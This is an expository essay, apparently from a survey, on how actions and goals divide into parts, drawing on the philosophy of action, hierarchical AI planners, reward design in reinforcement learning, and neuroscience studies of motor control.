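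Small thinks the bus case is harder to dismiss because nobody can wait from noon until 12:07 without waiting through 12:02, whereas the man could have pushed the stone slightly to one side of β. Even so, Small doubts that these smaller pieces are useful as means. It helps a beginner to know that making an omelette starts with breaking an egg, but not that it starts with doing some of the making of an omelette.

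Hornsby's reply seems right if we are asking how many things someone has done. Dividing the time as finely as we like doesn't give the man with the stone endlessly many tasks.

### Things we can just do

Philosophers who disagree with Thompson often appeal to basic actions, which a person does directly rather than by doing something else. Hornsby thinks some actions must be basic, because nobody could ever start acting if they had to do something else before every action.

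Small makes a similar argument about knowing how. Someone who knows that you make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding an onion can't use this knowledge unless she also knows how to mix a Martini. She may know how to do that by doing other things, which she must also know how to do, but at some point she must know how to do something directly. Otherwise, Small argues, each piece of knowledge would depend on another, and she couldn't act on any of them even if she knew infinitely many things.

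This argument conflicts with Thompson's less than it appears to. It shows that a series of actions, each done by doing another, has to end, while Thompson's is about whether an action has a smallest part. Ben can draw a line in one stroke although the line has endlessly many segments. Similarly, raising his arm may be something he does directly, even though it takes time and has earlier and later stages.

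Other philosophers put the lower limit in different places. Vogler allows that there may be "atomic actions", which have no further actions as parts, and blinking may be an example. Anscombe's limit depends on what the agent knows. The man at the pump flexes the muscles in his arm, but he normally can't say how he does it, so flexing them isn't a further intentional action. A common view today is that skill guides the movements below this limit, so a practised typist decides which words to write but not how to move each finger.

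Small thinks this view leaves the agent too little to do. If you slam your hand on a table and knock over the first of a row of dominoes, you watch the others fall as anyone else in the room would. He argues that a woman tying her shoelaces would be in much the same position if she had no practical grasp of her finger movements. It would then be hard to see how she could be tying the laces intentionally.

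He proposes that a basic action can have parts that are steps for the agent, but that she understands them through the whole. To make a cheese and pickle sandwich, we butter bread, cut cheese and spread pickle, each of which we can learn without knowing anything about sandwiches. But we can't properly understand the movements in a short parallel turn on skis, such as extending the legs explosively and leaning on the downhill pole, until we have some idea of the turn. A beginner puts the turn together from pieces she learned first, and her turns are often stiff, whereas an expert's grasp of the pieces depends on knowing how to make the whole turn.

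Small points out that an expert can exaggerate the swing of her legs to show a friend what to do, or spend an hour practising just the leg extension. This is good evidence that she can tell the parts of the turn apart. It is weaker evidence that she does each one intentionally when she is skiing down the mountain, because teaching and practising give her special reasons to attend to the parts. Small replies that the expert can't make a short parallel turn without doing these things. That shows they are parts of the turn, but she may still not aim at some of them separately.

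Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, rejects both the claim that all intentional actions divide into basic ones and Thompson's claim that none do. Frost argues that how an action divides is up to the agent. If the man with the stone chalks a line at β and decides to rest there, pushing the stone to the line plausibly becomes one of the things he sets out to do.

If Frost is right, we can't find the bottom of the milk tree from the type of action alone. A toddler learning to open the fridge may have to get both hands around the handle and then remember to lean back, while Ben just opens it.

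## Formal methods for breaking down tasks and goal states

In computer science, automated planners are programs that find sequences of actions, for instance for a robot or a delivery firm. A planner has to divide a large problem first, and the programmer must specify exactly what it divides and what replaces it. Some planners divide tasks and others divide goal states, so they are a good test of the claim that only a type of action can be at the top of a tree of subactions.

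Both sorts of planner describe the world in the same way. A state is the set of facts, such as "the milk is in the fridge", that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In classical planning, which goes back to a 1971 program called STRIPS, a goal is a list of facts, and a plan achieves the goal if all those facts are true at the end. Such a goal describes a set of world states but doesn't specify which actions to take to reach one.

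### Tasks and methods

Planners that divide tasks use hierarchical task networks. Programmers had been building such planners since the 1970s, but Erol, Hendler and Nau complained in *UMCP* (1994) that nobody had yet given a clear procedure and proved that it works. They did both, and distinguished three kinds of task. A primitive task is an action the agent can carry out directly, such as turning on a switch. A goal task is a property to make true, such as having a house. A compound task, such as building a house, involves several other tasks, such as laying the foundation and putting up the walls.

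Having a house and building one are different tasks, because someone who buys a house has achieved the first but not the second. Another example is a round trip to New York. The traveller starts and finishes at home, so if her goal is to be at home, it is already true before she leaves. In this theory, an agent can accomplish a goal task that is already true by doing nothing, so she could complete her trip without leaving home. As with going for a stroll, the final state doesn't capture the purpose of the trip.

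A method gives one way of accomplishing a task that isn't primitive. It pairs the task with a network of smaller tasks and with constraints on them, for example that one must come before another. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, give the example of someone in Washington who wants to go to Las Vegas, see a show and get rich there, and then go home. One method for going from X to Y is to rent a car and drive. The planner works as follows:

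1. If only primitive tasks are left, put them in an order that meets all the constraints, and stop.
2. Otherwise, pick a task that isn't primitive.
3. Choose a method for it.
4. Replace the task with the method's smaller tasks.
5. Look for conflicts between tasks, deal with them, and start again.

In the first round, the planner might replace "go to Las Vegas" with "rent a car" and "drive to Las Vegas". It then has to check for conflicts, because a traveller who spends all her money on the car can't afford the show.

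Step 4 divides "go to Las Vegas" into smaller tasks and removes it from the network. The planner makes no further check that the traveller has gone there. Doing the smaller tasks in the required way counts as doing the larger one, much as we would expect if they were its parts.

A method's subtasks aren't always parts of the task, though. A method for flying to New York includes making a reservation, which the traveller may do weeks before she leaves. The reservation is a means to the journey, not part of it. A method can also pick a more specific way of doing the task, such as flying instead of driving. The planner stores all these kinds of method in the same format, so a task network needn't be a part-whole hierarchy, even though its tasks are types of action.

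The smaller tasks can also include goals. Erol and colleagues' method for putting one toy block on another has three tasks: get the first block clear, get the second block clear, and move the first onto the second. The first two are goal tasks. If nothing is on a block to begin with, the planner accomplishes "get the block clear" without moving anything. This counts against reading the task as an action, even though "clear" can be a result verb like "clean".

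### Subgoals that lead to a goal

Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012), in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*, divide goal states instead. In their hierarchical goal networks, a method contains a sequence of subgoals, each of which is a set of facts. Their method for moving a crate by truck from location l₁ to location l₂ in the same city has four:

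truck at l₁ → crate in truck → truck at l₂ → crate at l₂

This list doesn't mention driving, loading or unloading. The planner finds those actions by looking for ones whose effects include something it needs.

A second method is for moving a crate between cities. Its subgoals are that the crate is at the first airport, then at the second airport, and finally at its destination. The planner can achieve the first subgoal with the truck method and the second with a similar method for planes. The result is a tree with several levels of states above a row of actions.

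So a goal state can be at the top of a tree that ends in actions. But the subgoals aren't parts of the goal state. By the time the crate is at l₂, the truck is no longer at l₁ and the crate is no longer in the truck, so the first two subgoals have to be true earlier and false at the end. The parts of the state in which the crate is at l₂ are the crate and the place, and neither is a subgoal. Uithol and colleagues were right that listing the parts of a desired state doesn't tell anyone how to reach it. Goal states can still form a hierarchy based on a relation other than part to whole.

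Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Planning*, put both kinds of network into one theory. If a method divides a task t into t₁ and t₂, or a goal g into g₁ and g₂, the planner's list changes like this:

task: ⟨t⟩ becomes ⟨t₁, t₂⟩

goal: ⟨g⟩ becomes ⟨g₁, g₂, g⟩

The planner replaces a task with its subtasks, but it keeps a goal on the list after its subgoals and removes the goal only when it is true in the current state.

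Suppose Ben's goal is for the milk to be on the table. If Carla has already put it there, the planner can cross the goal off and Ben can stay in his chair. If his task is to fetch the milk, he has to carry out one of the methods for fetching it. (Once the planner has put subgoals in front of the goal, though, it has to deal with them first, even if the milk turns up in the meantime.)

The two kinds of network also treat shared steps differently. If Ben has to fetch milk and butter, both tasks may include opening the fridge, and a strict task planner will have him open it twice. Some planning languages therefore let two tasks share a subtask, so that opening the fridge once counts for both. This rule is unnecessary in goal networks because once the fridge is open, the subgoal "the fridge is open" is true wherever it appears on the list.

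Alford and colleagues also consider planners that may insert any useful action, whether or not a method includes it. A planner with goals can then ignore its methods, choose an order for its initial subgoals, and look for any actions that lead from one to the next. A planner with tasks still needs its methods, because only they determine what counts as doing a task.

Insertion affects how hard it is to find out whether a plan exists. With insertion, the problem is PSPACE-complete for goal networks, so a computer can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For task networks it is NEXPTIME-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. Without insertion, both problems are only semi-decidable if tasks or subgoals can come in more than one order, meaning that a program can find a plan if there is one but may search forever if there isn't.

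Shivashankar and colleagues prove that goal networks are as expressive as task networks in which the subtasks have a fixed order. Any problem of one kind can be translated into one of the other kind that is solvable exactly when the original is. To turn a task into a goal, they add a fact to the state, such as "the milk has been fetched", which becomes true when the last subtask is complete. But this fact records what happened, so the proof doesn't show that fetching milk is a goal about how things are at the end.

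In the other direction, each goal g becomes a task with several methods. One method has no subtasks and applies when g is true. The others do something useful and then repeat the same task. Alford and colleagues, who use a similar translation, don't recommend it for planning, because it hides information that was explicit in the goals.

The choice also affects how much programmers have to write. Shivashankar and colleagues compared their goal planner with SHOP2, a well-known task planner, on five kinds of problem, including deliveries and stacking blocks. The two performed about equally well, but the descriptions written for the goal planner were about half as long on average. SHOP2 needed many extra methods and bookkeeping steps.

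### Three blocks

A conjunctive goal, which asks for two facts at once, seems to have parts even without a method. "A is on B and B is on C" contains "A is on B" and "B is on C". If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of states that satisfy the two halves, then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

Every state in G is also in G₁, so the set of states for half the goal is larger than the set for the whole goal. Each half sets a weaker condition on the same final state, and meeting one half need not be a step towards meeting both.

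The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, shows why this matters. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

If the agent starts with "A is on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts with "B is on C", it can do that in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a pile of three, and the agent has to take B off C to free it. In either order, finishing one half of the goal as quickly as possible means undoing it to achieve the other.

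The shortest solution has three moves:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Under Erol and colleagues' method for putting one block on another, moves 1 and 3 belong to getting A onto B, since the first clears A and the third moves it. Move 2 belongs to the other half of the goal, getting B onto C. The agent therefore has to interrupt its plan for getting A onto B to put B onto C.

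Shivashankar and colleagues warn programmers against turning a conjunctive goal into a sequence of two tasks, first "achieve A on B" and then "achieve B on C". An agent could accomplish both tasks and still finish with A on the table. They report that the organisers of a planning competition in 2000 disqualified SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, because an incorrect translation into tasks made it give a wrong answer.

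A goal network can't go wrong in this way, because the whole conjunction stays on the list until both halves are true together. But it can fail to find a plan. In Shivashankar and colleagues' theory, the planner may use an action only if it makes at least one fact in the current goal true and none of them false. Without a method, it can't start by moving C to the table, because C being on the table isn't part of the goal. It can only move B onto C, and then no further action is permitted. It needs a method with the subgoals "C is on the table", "B is on C" and "A is on B", in that order, and someone has to work out that the first subgoal would help.

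### Goals that combine and behaviours that don't

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a similar problem with a rat and some cheese. Goal A is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. Goal B is to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal makes a detour to one of the small cheeses. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals first and then look for the best route, the rat collects all three cheeses. In their notation, where π\* is the best behaviour for a goal and ⊕ combines two things,

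π\*(A) ⊕ π\*(B) ≠ π\*(A ⊕ B)

Averaging is an especially bad way of combining routes. If the rat followed one route and then went back for the other small cheese, it would still reach everything, though it would walk further than necessary. The blocks are a harder case because the second plan undoes what the first achieved. In both examples the combined goal is easy to state, but combining the best plans for the separate goals doesn't produce the best plan for the combined goal.

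Abel and Ho also ask which goals a reward function can express. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which agents learn from rewards, a reward function gives a number for each step, and the agent tries to get the highest total:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward function divides a goal another way, into scores for separate moments. In the simplest version, called a Markov reward, each score depends only on the current situation, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

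Some goals don't divide like this. Abel and Ho describe a result that Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 about policies, which are rules that assign an action to each state. For some ways of sorting an agent's possible policies into good and bad, no Markov reward gives every good policy a higher value than every bad one.

A pair of socks illustrates the problem. Ben puts on his left sock and then his right, choosing red or blue each time, and he only wants them to match. Let the score for each sock depend on its colour and on which foot it goes on, but not on what the other foot is wearing. Whatever the scores are,

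value(red, red) + value(blue, blue) = value(red, blue) + value(blue, red)

because both sides add up the same four scores. The two matching pairs therefore can't both beat the two odd pairs. If the state records the colour of the first sock, the problem disappears, since the score for the second sock can then depend on whether it matches. As with castling in chess, whether the goal fits depends on how much of the past we put into the state.

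The second result Abel and Ho describe, by Bowling and colleagues in 2023, covers agents that can take their whole history into account. A Markov reward can express a preference between policies if and only if the preference meets five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which require, for example, that the agent can rank any two options and that the rankings don't go in a circle. The fifth concerns how delay affects the value of outcomes. They note that not everyone accepts the axioms. The philosopher Ruth Chang, for instance, denies that we can always compare two experiences.

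Rewarding an extra subgoal can also change what an agent aims at. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, someone wants to run the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving.

The remedy, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, is to base the reward on a measure of progress, Φ. Leaving out discounting, a move from state s to state s′ earns

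Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

She gains points when she gets faster and loses the same number if she slips back to her old time. Improving and then slipping back leaves her with no net points, so the extra rewards help her progress without changing which way of training is best.

### Goals made of states and actions

Some goals require several things to happen in order. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a class that includes these. Their simplest goals have the form

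φ = O([(s, a) ∈ g])

Here g is a set of state-action pairs (s, a), and O specifies whether such a pair must occur "now", "next" or "eventually".

This form covers goals that specify a world state, a type of action, or both. For "eventually, the table is clear", g contains every pair in which the table is clear, whatever the agent is doing. For "eventually, drink", it contains every pair in which the action is drinking, whatever the state. Richens and colleagues give an example that needs both, in which a robot that has to alert an engineer to a broken machine must be where the engineer is and give the alert there.

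A larger goal can combine subgoals in two ways. The first is a sequence, ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩, in which the agent must achieve each subgoal before the next. The second joins alternatives with "or". For example, a robot can either fix a machine itself, through a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer may be the better choice.

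In a sequence, the subgoals really are parts of the goal, because the goal is a condition on a stretch of history and each subgoal concerns a stage of it. The three blocks show how much this differs from a conjunction:

- **sequence:** eventually A is on B, and after that, eventually B is on C
- **conjunction:** eventually A is on B and B is on C at the same time

An agent that puts A on B and then takes A off to put B on C satisfies the first goal but not the second.

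Richens and colleagues don't claim to cover every goal. They chose this class for a proof about what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals in a world that it fully observes. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n subgoals, with a failure rate δ compared with the best possible agent, its choices reveal the probability P of any change in its surroundings to within

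√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance and a failure rate of 10 percent, this bound is about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. Longer sequences are harder because the agent has to judge what each step will make possible later. An agent that is only good at achieving goals on its next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

The father wants his baby to stay asleep. Their three time operators do not include "always", so they could state this goal only for a fixed number of steps, as "asleep now, and asleep next, and asleep after that".

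### How people choose subgoals

None of this shows whether people divide goals in the same way. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Carlos Correa, Mark Ho and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the resulting plan much worse.

Choosing an intermediate goal can greatly reduce the search. Suppose someone has three choices at each step and her destination is ten steps away. She would have to check 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes to cover them all. If she first picks a place halfway, she has two searches of 3⁵ routes each, or 486 in all. But if that place is out of her way, she will walk farther than necessary.

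Correa and colleagues worked out what their theory predicts for all 11,117 possible ways of linking eight places into a single network. They then tested 806 people on 30 of these networks, chosen at random, and asked them which places they would use as subgoals. The answers fitted the theory better than two rival accounts of how an ideal planner would divide the task.

A simple rule fitted the answers even better: people tended to choose places with high betweenness centrality, which means that many of the shortest routes between other places pass through them. The theory helps explain why this is a good rule, but people may follow it without weighing how much effort planning takes. The study also relied partly on people's reports of their subgoals, and they may not use the same places when they are just trying to get somewhere.

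Being on the bridge is a subgoal in the same sense as the truck being at l₁. A woman crossing the city wants to be on the bridge only because it gets her to the other side, and she has left it by the time she reaches her destination.

### What orders goal states

Hobbs and Gordon formalize this relation in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*. They allow goals to be types of event or state. One goal is a subgoal of another only if the agent has both and believes the first belongs to a "causal complex" for the second. A causal complex contains everything that has to happen or be true for the effect to occur. For example, someone who wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on will normally want to flip the switch.

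Since the subgoal relation depends on what the agent believes, a subgoal can be useless. If a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing to get a green light, pressing it is one of her subgoals even if the button isn't connected to anything. A part of an action can't be useless in this way, because something that contributes nothing to the action isn't part of it.

Hobbs and Gordon also distinguish subgoals from constitution. When Pat flies to Toronto, her flying there constitutes her going there, which they represent with a separate relation called "generates". Their subgoal relation and the part-whole relation are both transitive, so diagrams of the two could look the same. If the truck's being at l₁ is a subgoal of the crate's reaching the airport, and that is a subgoal of the crate's reaching another city, then the truck's being at l₁ is a subgoal of the crate's reaching the other city,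 but it isn't part of the crate's being there.

The lowest level of such a hierarchy can also include events that aren't actions. Hobbs and Gordon describe two people who start a car by pushing it to the top of a hill, letting it roll down the other side and then releasing the clutch. The plan can rely on the rolling because it will happen without anyone having to do it.

So goal states do form hierarchies, ordered by the relation of means to end. The agent wants to bring about each lower state because she thinks it will help bring about the state above it. The lower state usually has to come first, though sometimes it has to last until the higher goal is reached, as a block must stay clear until another block is being moved onto it.

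Having the truck at l₁ helps to get the crate delivered, but according to Hobbs and Gordon, wanting the crate delivered causes someone to want the truck at l₁. A causal hierarchy with the larger goal at the top would therefore have to consist of the agent's wants, not the states she wants to bring about.

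## How goals control action in the body and brain

Uithol and colleagues often write that the goal of getting milk causes someone to walk to the kitchen, but they must mean the representation of that goal. Researchers commonly assume that the control hierarchy has the same structure as the action it produces. If they are right, the milk tree describes both what Ben does on the way to the fridge and how his brain controls it.

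### Commands instead of parts

In a causal hierarchy, each element influences those below it. If the milk tree is read this way, Ben's representation of getting milk activates a command to get up, which activates commands to bend forward and stretch his legs. Uithol and colleagues argue that this can't be the same hierarchy as the part-whole one, because a cause and its effect have to exist separately, which means nothing causes its own parts. A head, for example, doesn't cause its eyes or nose. Likewise, if fetching milk consists of walking to the kitchen, opening the fridge and so on, the fetching can't also cause the walking.

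On this argument, a single trip to the kitchen can still involve both hierarchies. A state of Ben's brain can cause him to walk and then to open the fridge, and the walking and the opening can be parts of his fetching the milk. Uithol and colleagues accept this and deny only that the two hierarchies must match.

If a higher element exists separately from the ones below it, it doesn't have to be more complex than they are, so a simple representation of milk could set off a long and complicated trip. The top element can also be any of the three forms of goal, an action type, a world state or an object. For example, a representation of drinking, of a clean table or of the cup could cause someone to reach for the cup.

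A causal hierarchy also implies things about the brain that a part-whole hierarchy doesn't. In a part-whole hierarchy of what Ben does, we can include "open the fridge" above "grip the handle" and "pull", or leave it out to save space. In a causal hierarchy, including it means that Ben has a representation or command for opening the fridge, separate from those for gripping and pulling. Leaving it out means that his representation of getting milk controls the gripping and pulling directly. At most one of these is true of Ben on a given morning.

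### Influence in other directions

Uithol and colleagues don't think that causation alone can put the levels in order. The nervous system relies on feedback, so influence runs upwards as well as downwards, and we can't simply rank each element above whatever it influences. *Everyday robotic action* (De Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) gives the example of someone making pancakes. If she pours a little milk outside the bowl, she only needs to quickly correct her hand movement, but if she accidentally empties the whole carton, she may have to give up on pancakes. When movements can change goals as well as the other way round, Uithol and colleagues see no principled reason to put goals at the top.

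Elements on the same level also influence each other. In an experiment by Cohen and Rosenbaum, people took hold of an upright cylinder on one platform and moved it to another that was higher or lower. They tended to grasp it near the bottom when moving it up and near the top when moving it down, which let them finish in a comfortable posture. When they then had to put the cylinder back, their grasp depended largely on the first one. They tended to grasp it in the same place as before, even though someone who had just moved it up would have done better to grasp it near the top.

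The next step can affect the current one too. When people say "tulip", they round their lips for the "u" before they have pronounced the "t". In 1980, Gentner, Grudin and Conway filmed a typist who typed 90 words a minute. For 96 percent of keystrokes, the finger started moving before the previous keystroke was complete, by an average of 137 milliseconds.

Uithol and colleagues think the tree turns into a mesh when influence runs up, down and sideways. Sideways influence seems the smaller problem, since colonels in an army can talk to each other and still rank below the general. Upward feedback is harder to fit into a hierarchy, but colonels also send reports to the general, and a report has a different role from an order.

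A defender of the causal hierarchy could look for a similar difference in the brain. If Ben decides on butter instead of milk, his hand has to go to a different shelf. But if he opens the fridge with his left hand instead of his right, he still wants milk. Finding the milk carton empty may change his goal, but most changes in his movements don't. This asymmetry would justify putting the goal on top. But it goes beyond the fact that one element influences another, so it supports Uithol and colleagues' conclusion that causal relations alone don't fix the order.

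### A monkey's arm, a hand and a leg

Uithol and colleagues also cite evidence that the control hierarchy contains elements missing from the action hierarchy, and the reverse.

Graziano and Aflalo electrically stimulated premotor areas of macaque monkeys' brains for half a second to a second, which is long for this kind of experiment. The stimulation produced whole sequences of movement. In one, the monkey closed its hand, brought it to its mouth, turned its head towards the hand and opened its mouth. If an obstacle blocked the arm's path, the arm got stuck against it. Uithol and colleagues infer that the brain stores basic chunks of behaviour and has separate elements that adapt them, for example to the location of a target or to an obstacle. Dividing the action into subactions wouldn't yield these adapting elements.

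However, the chunk fits the ordinary tree fairly well. Grasping food, bringing it to the mouth and opening the mouth are the steps anyone would list for eating a grape. Only the adapting elements don't fit the tree, and the experiment supports them indirectly, by showing what the monkey's arm failed to do when an electric current replaced normal brain activity.

The second example is a precision grip, in which someone picks up a small object between thumb and index finger. Uithol and colleagues cite work by Mason, Gomez and Ebner as evidence that the nervous system starts from a grasp with the whole hand and then refines it, here by holding back the other three fingers. Someone describing the grip would probably divide it into a movement of the thumb and a movement of the index finger, without mentioning the other three. Mason and colleagues studied how the parts of the hand move together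 during reaching, so their work supports the claim about neural control only indirectly.

Walking has parts that the control hierarchy lacks. Networks of nerve cells called central pattern generators are thought to produce the rhythm of the muscles, but they aren't enough for a smooth and efficient gait. Citing a study by Whittington and colleagues of the forces at people's joints as they walk, Uithol and colleagues point out that stretchy muscles and tendons and the leg's inertia also help produce the movement. The brain therefore doesn't have to command every stage of the leg's swing.

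These examples count against the assumption that we can find the brain's commands by listing the parts of an action. They are weaker evidence that no action hierarchy could match those commands. Once we know about the three fingers, we can revise the hierarchy to include keeping them out of the way. Uithol and colleagues recommend something similar, constantly alternating between collecting neural data and revising the hierarchy. Walking is the hardest of the three cases to handle this way, because tendons and gravity bring about some of its movements without a command.

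### Ranking goals by how long they last

Uithol and colleagues propose keeping the hierarchy but ordering it differently, so that the higher elements are the ones that the brain represents for longer or more stably. Ben's representation of getting milk lasts for the whole trip, while his representation of gripping the handle lasts for a second or two. In their view, the representation of milk has more influence because it lasts longer, and it is at the top because it has more influence. The usual reasoning instead explains its influence by its position at the top.

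They take the idea partly from an experiment with a robot. In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, Yamashita and Tani (2008) trained a network to control a small humanoid robot at a workbench. The robot learned five behaviours: moving a cube up and down, left and right, or backward and forward (three times each), touching the cube with one hand, and clapping three times. The network received eight joint angles and the cube's position, and predicted their values a moment later. The predicted joint angles then served as commands to the robot's arms.

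Earlier models often gave each basic movement its own module and added a higher module to switch between them. Yamashita and Tani point out that this design has conflicting requirements. A module should treat similar movements as the same, so that it can cope with a cube in slightly different places, but it should also distinguish one basic movement from another, even when the two are similar.

Their network had no such modules. It had fast units and slow units, which differed in a time constant, τ. In a common way of writing such networks, a unit's internal state u changes like this:

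u(t + 1) = (1 − 1/τ) · u(t) + (1/τ) · input(t)

A unit with a larger τ keeps more of its old state at each step. The fast units had a τ of 5 and kept 80 percent, while the slow ones had a τ of 70 and kept almost 99 percent. After 20 steps, a fast unit retains about 1 percent of its original state and a slow unit retains 75 percent, not counting what other units send back to it.

After training, the fast units repeated the same pattern of activity each time the robot repeated a movement. The slow units stayed roughly constant during the repetitions and changed when the robot switched to another movement. The network could also combine its movements into new sequences. Uithol and colleagues stress that the behaviour came from the interaction between the fast and slow units, and that the slow units didn't control the fast ones.

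The robot supports this reading less than their summary suggests. They write that every unit in the network connected to every other, but Yamashita and Tani left out direct connections from the input units to the slow units, which shielded the slow units from moment-to-moment changes. Yamashita and Tani also set the slow units' starting state according to the task, so these units had information about the goal before the robot moved, much as a top level would. The network shows that a robot doesn't need a separate module for each movement, but it doesn't show that goals can emerge from interplay alone.

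Two later robot studies fit this more cautious reading. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* (2011) reports that networks with different timescales developed different internal structures, so the timescales do seem to matter. *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia* (2012) describes a robot that had to switch between two behaviours when someone moved an object. According to that study, such a robot must have an internal representation of its current task, the "intention/goal", and be able to switch it.

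Uithol and colleagues find the same ordering in Etienne Koechlin's model of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's surface. The model has four kinds of control. A cook takes bread out of the oven when a timer beeps (sensory control). If the kitchen has several ovens, the one she goes to may depend on whose timer it is (contextual control). Today she also looks after a colleague's oven because he is away (episodic control). If the timer goes off while she is making a sauce, she has to keep the sauce in mind and come back to it (branching control). Each kind covers a longer stretch of time than the one before and involves areas further forward in the brain.

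Koechlin and colleagues present this as a cascade. Jeon (2014), in *Hierarchical processing in the prefrontal cortex in a variety of cognitive domains*, also describes it as a series of top-down selections, and reports that several brain-scanning studies found the same back-to-front arrangement. Uithol and colleagues object that when a task needs longer-lasting control, the areas at the front become active in addition to the others. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour emerges from interaction between the areas, not from the front passing goals down.

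The scans don't favour either a cascade or an interaction on this point. If the front areas were sending instructions to the ones behind, we would expect both to be active. To choose between the two readings, we would need to know which way the influence runs, and we can't infer that from two areas being active together.

A more general problem with ordering goals by persistence is that how long a goal stays active doesn't always match how many subgoals it controls. Planer (2023), in *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, treats these as two separate ways a goal can be abstract. They often go together. Getting ready for work, for example, takes longer than brushing one's teeth and includes it. But the goal behind the brushing movements stays active for some time while controlling few subgoals or none.

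A goal's persistence is how long it guides behaviour, which doesn't show what other goals it serves. Suppose someone grips her toothbrush the whole time she is brushing but spends only 20 seconds on her front teeth. Ranking her goals by persistence puts gripping the brush above cleaning those teeth, even though she grips it in order to clean them. Uithol and colleagues themselves mention a swimmer whose pattern of strokes makes sense only if she wants to breathe as well as to go fast. They use the example to show that several goals can shape an action at once, which a tree with a single goal at the top can't easily represent. But the goal of breathing outlasts nearly every other goal, and it would be odd to rank it above fetching milk for that reason.

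### Making coffee without a goal

Researchers also disagree about whether the brain needs explicit goal representations. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice hold that routine actions such as making coffee depend on schemas, which are stored routines for things like adding sugar, and on the goals those schemas serve. In 2004, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut published a network that simulates such actions without schemas or goals.

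Botvinick and Plaut trained a neural network to make coffee and tea. As De Kleijn and colleagues describe it, one layer of units represents which object the network is looking at and which it is holding, and another represents the next action. Between them is a hidden layer whose units also receive their own earlier activity, so the network has some record of what it has been doing. It learned sequences that most people would draw as a tree, including some whose subactions can come in different orders, although its architecture contained no tree. When Botvinick and Plaut degraded the hidden layer, the network made the kind of slips that absent-minded people make.

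They also had two objections to goals. First, what a goal requires depends on the context. Cleaning the house for one's partner may differ from cleaning it for a visiting mother-in-law, and stirring egg yolks differs from stirring cement. This is a problem for models in which "stir" always triggers the same behaviour, but a model can have more specific goals. Second, some everyday activities, such as taking a walk or playing an instrument, seem to have no definable goal. This is true only if a goal has to be an end state, and strolling can itself be the goal.

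Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 that the network's slips don't match people's in kind or frequency. Matching human slips is a fair test, since both sides' models can produce slips. The mismatch counts against this particular network, but a better one might pass.

Botvinick and Plaut's network may also have goal representations. Stirring sugar into tea looks much like stirring it into coffee, so the network's input about the spoon and the cup may not show which drink it is making. Its hidden layer has to carry that information from earlier steps. If a pattern in the hidden layer stands for making tea and helps guide the next steps, it is a goal representation in an ordinary sense of the term, even though no single unit is labelled "tea". De Kleijn and colleagues similarly suggest that an explicit goal in one kind of model may correspond to an implicit one in the brain.

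Goals could also guide behaviour without a separate goal unit. According to the Theory of Event Coding, which Hommel developed with others, the brain represents an apple through many features, such as being green, edible and throwable. The feature "edible" gets more weight when someone is hungry, and "throwable" gets more when they are under attack. These weights affect what the person does with the apple, and together they could represent the current goal.

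### Skipped steps and swapped ones

Actions seem to have parts for the agent and not just for an observer. Planer notes that people sometimes leave out a single step, such as taking the lid off the toothpaste before squeezing the tube. They can also swap one step for another, so someone with an injured hand may take the lid off with her teeth and carry on as usual. We wouldn't expect either if actions had no parts for the agent.

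The forgotten lid is the weaker evidence, because Botvinick and Plaut's network also makes slips without separate representations of the steps.

Cooper and Shallice have a stronger argument based on steps that people sensibly leave out. Someone who butters two slices of toast doesn't put the knife down after the first slice and pick it up again for the second. Buttering is the important step, and picking up and putting down the knife support it. A system that represents what each step is for can use that information to skip supporting steps that are no longer needed. A system that has learned only the order of the steps lacks that information, though it could learn the shorter sequence from examples.

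The ability to swap one step for another supports a similar argument. A cook can flip a pancake by tossing it or by using a spatula. According to Cooper and Shallice, a model with goals can treat the two methods as interchangeable because both serve the goal of flipping the pancake, while a model without goals has to learn from examples that either method works. The evidence is decisive when somebody substitutes a step she has never used before, as the woman with the injured hand may do. Practice with the new step can't explain the substitution, so some state of hers must represent, in whatever form, what the usual step would have achieved.

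The interchangeable steps share a result, such as the pancake being turned over or the lid being off. Using one's teeth and using one's hand are specific ways of removing the lid, not parts of removing it. The evidence from swapping therefore supports a goal representation above the level of the step, but not a part-whole hierarchy. The goal could be a world state or a type of action named by its result.

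Planer sketches a system that would produce this behaviour. A high-level goal activates the first of its subgoals, which activates the first of its own, until the system reaches something the person can do directly. When she achieves a subgoal, the system moves on to the next. If she can't achieve one, the goal above it stays active while the system looks for a substitute. The system reconsiders the higher goal only if there is no substitute, so it changes as few goals as possible.

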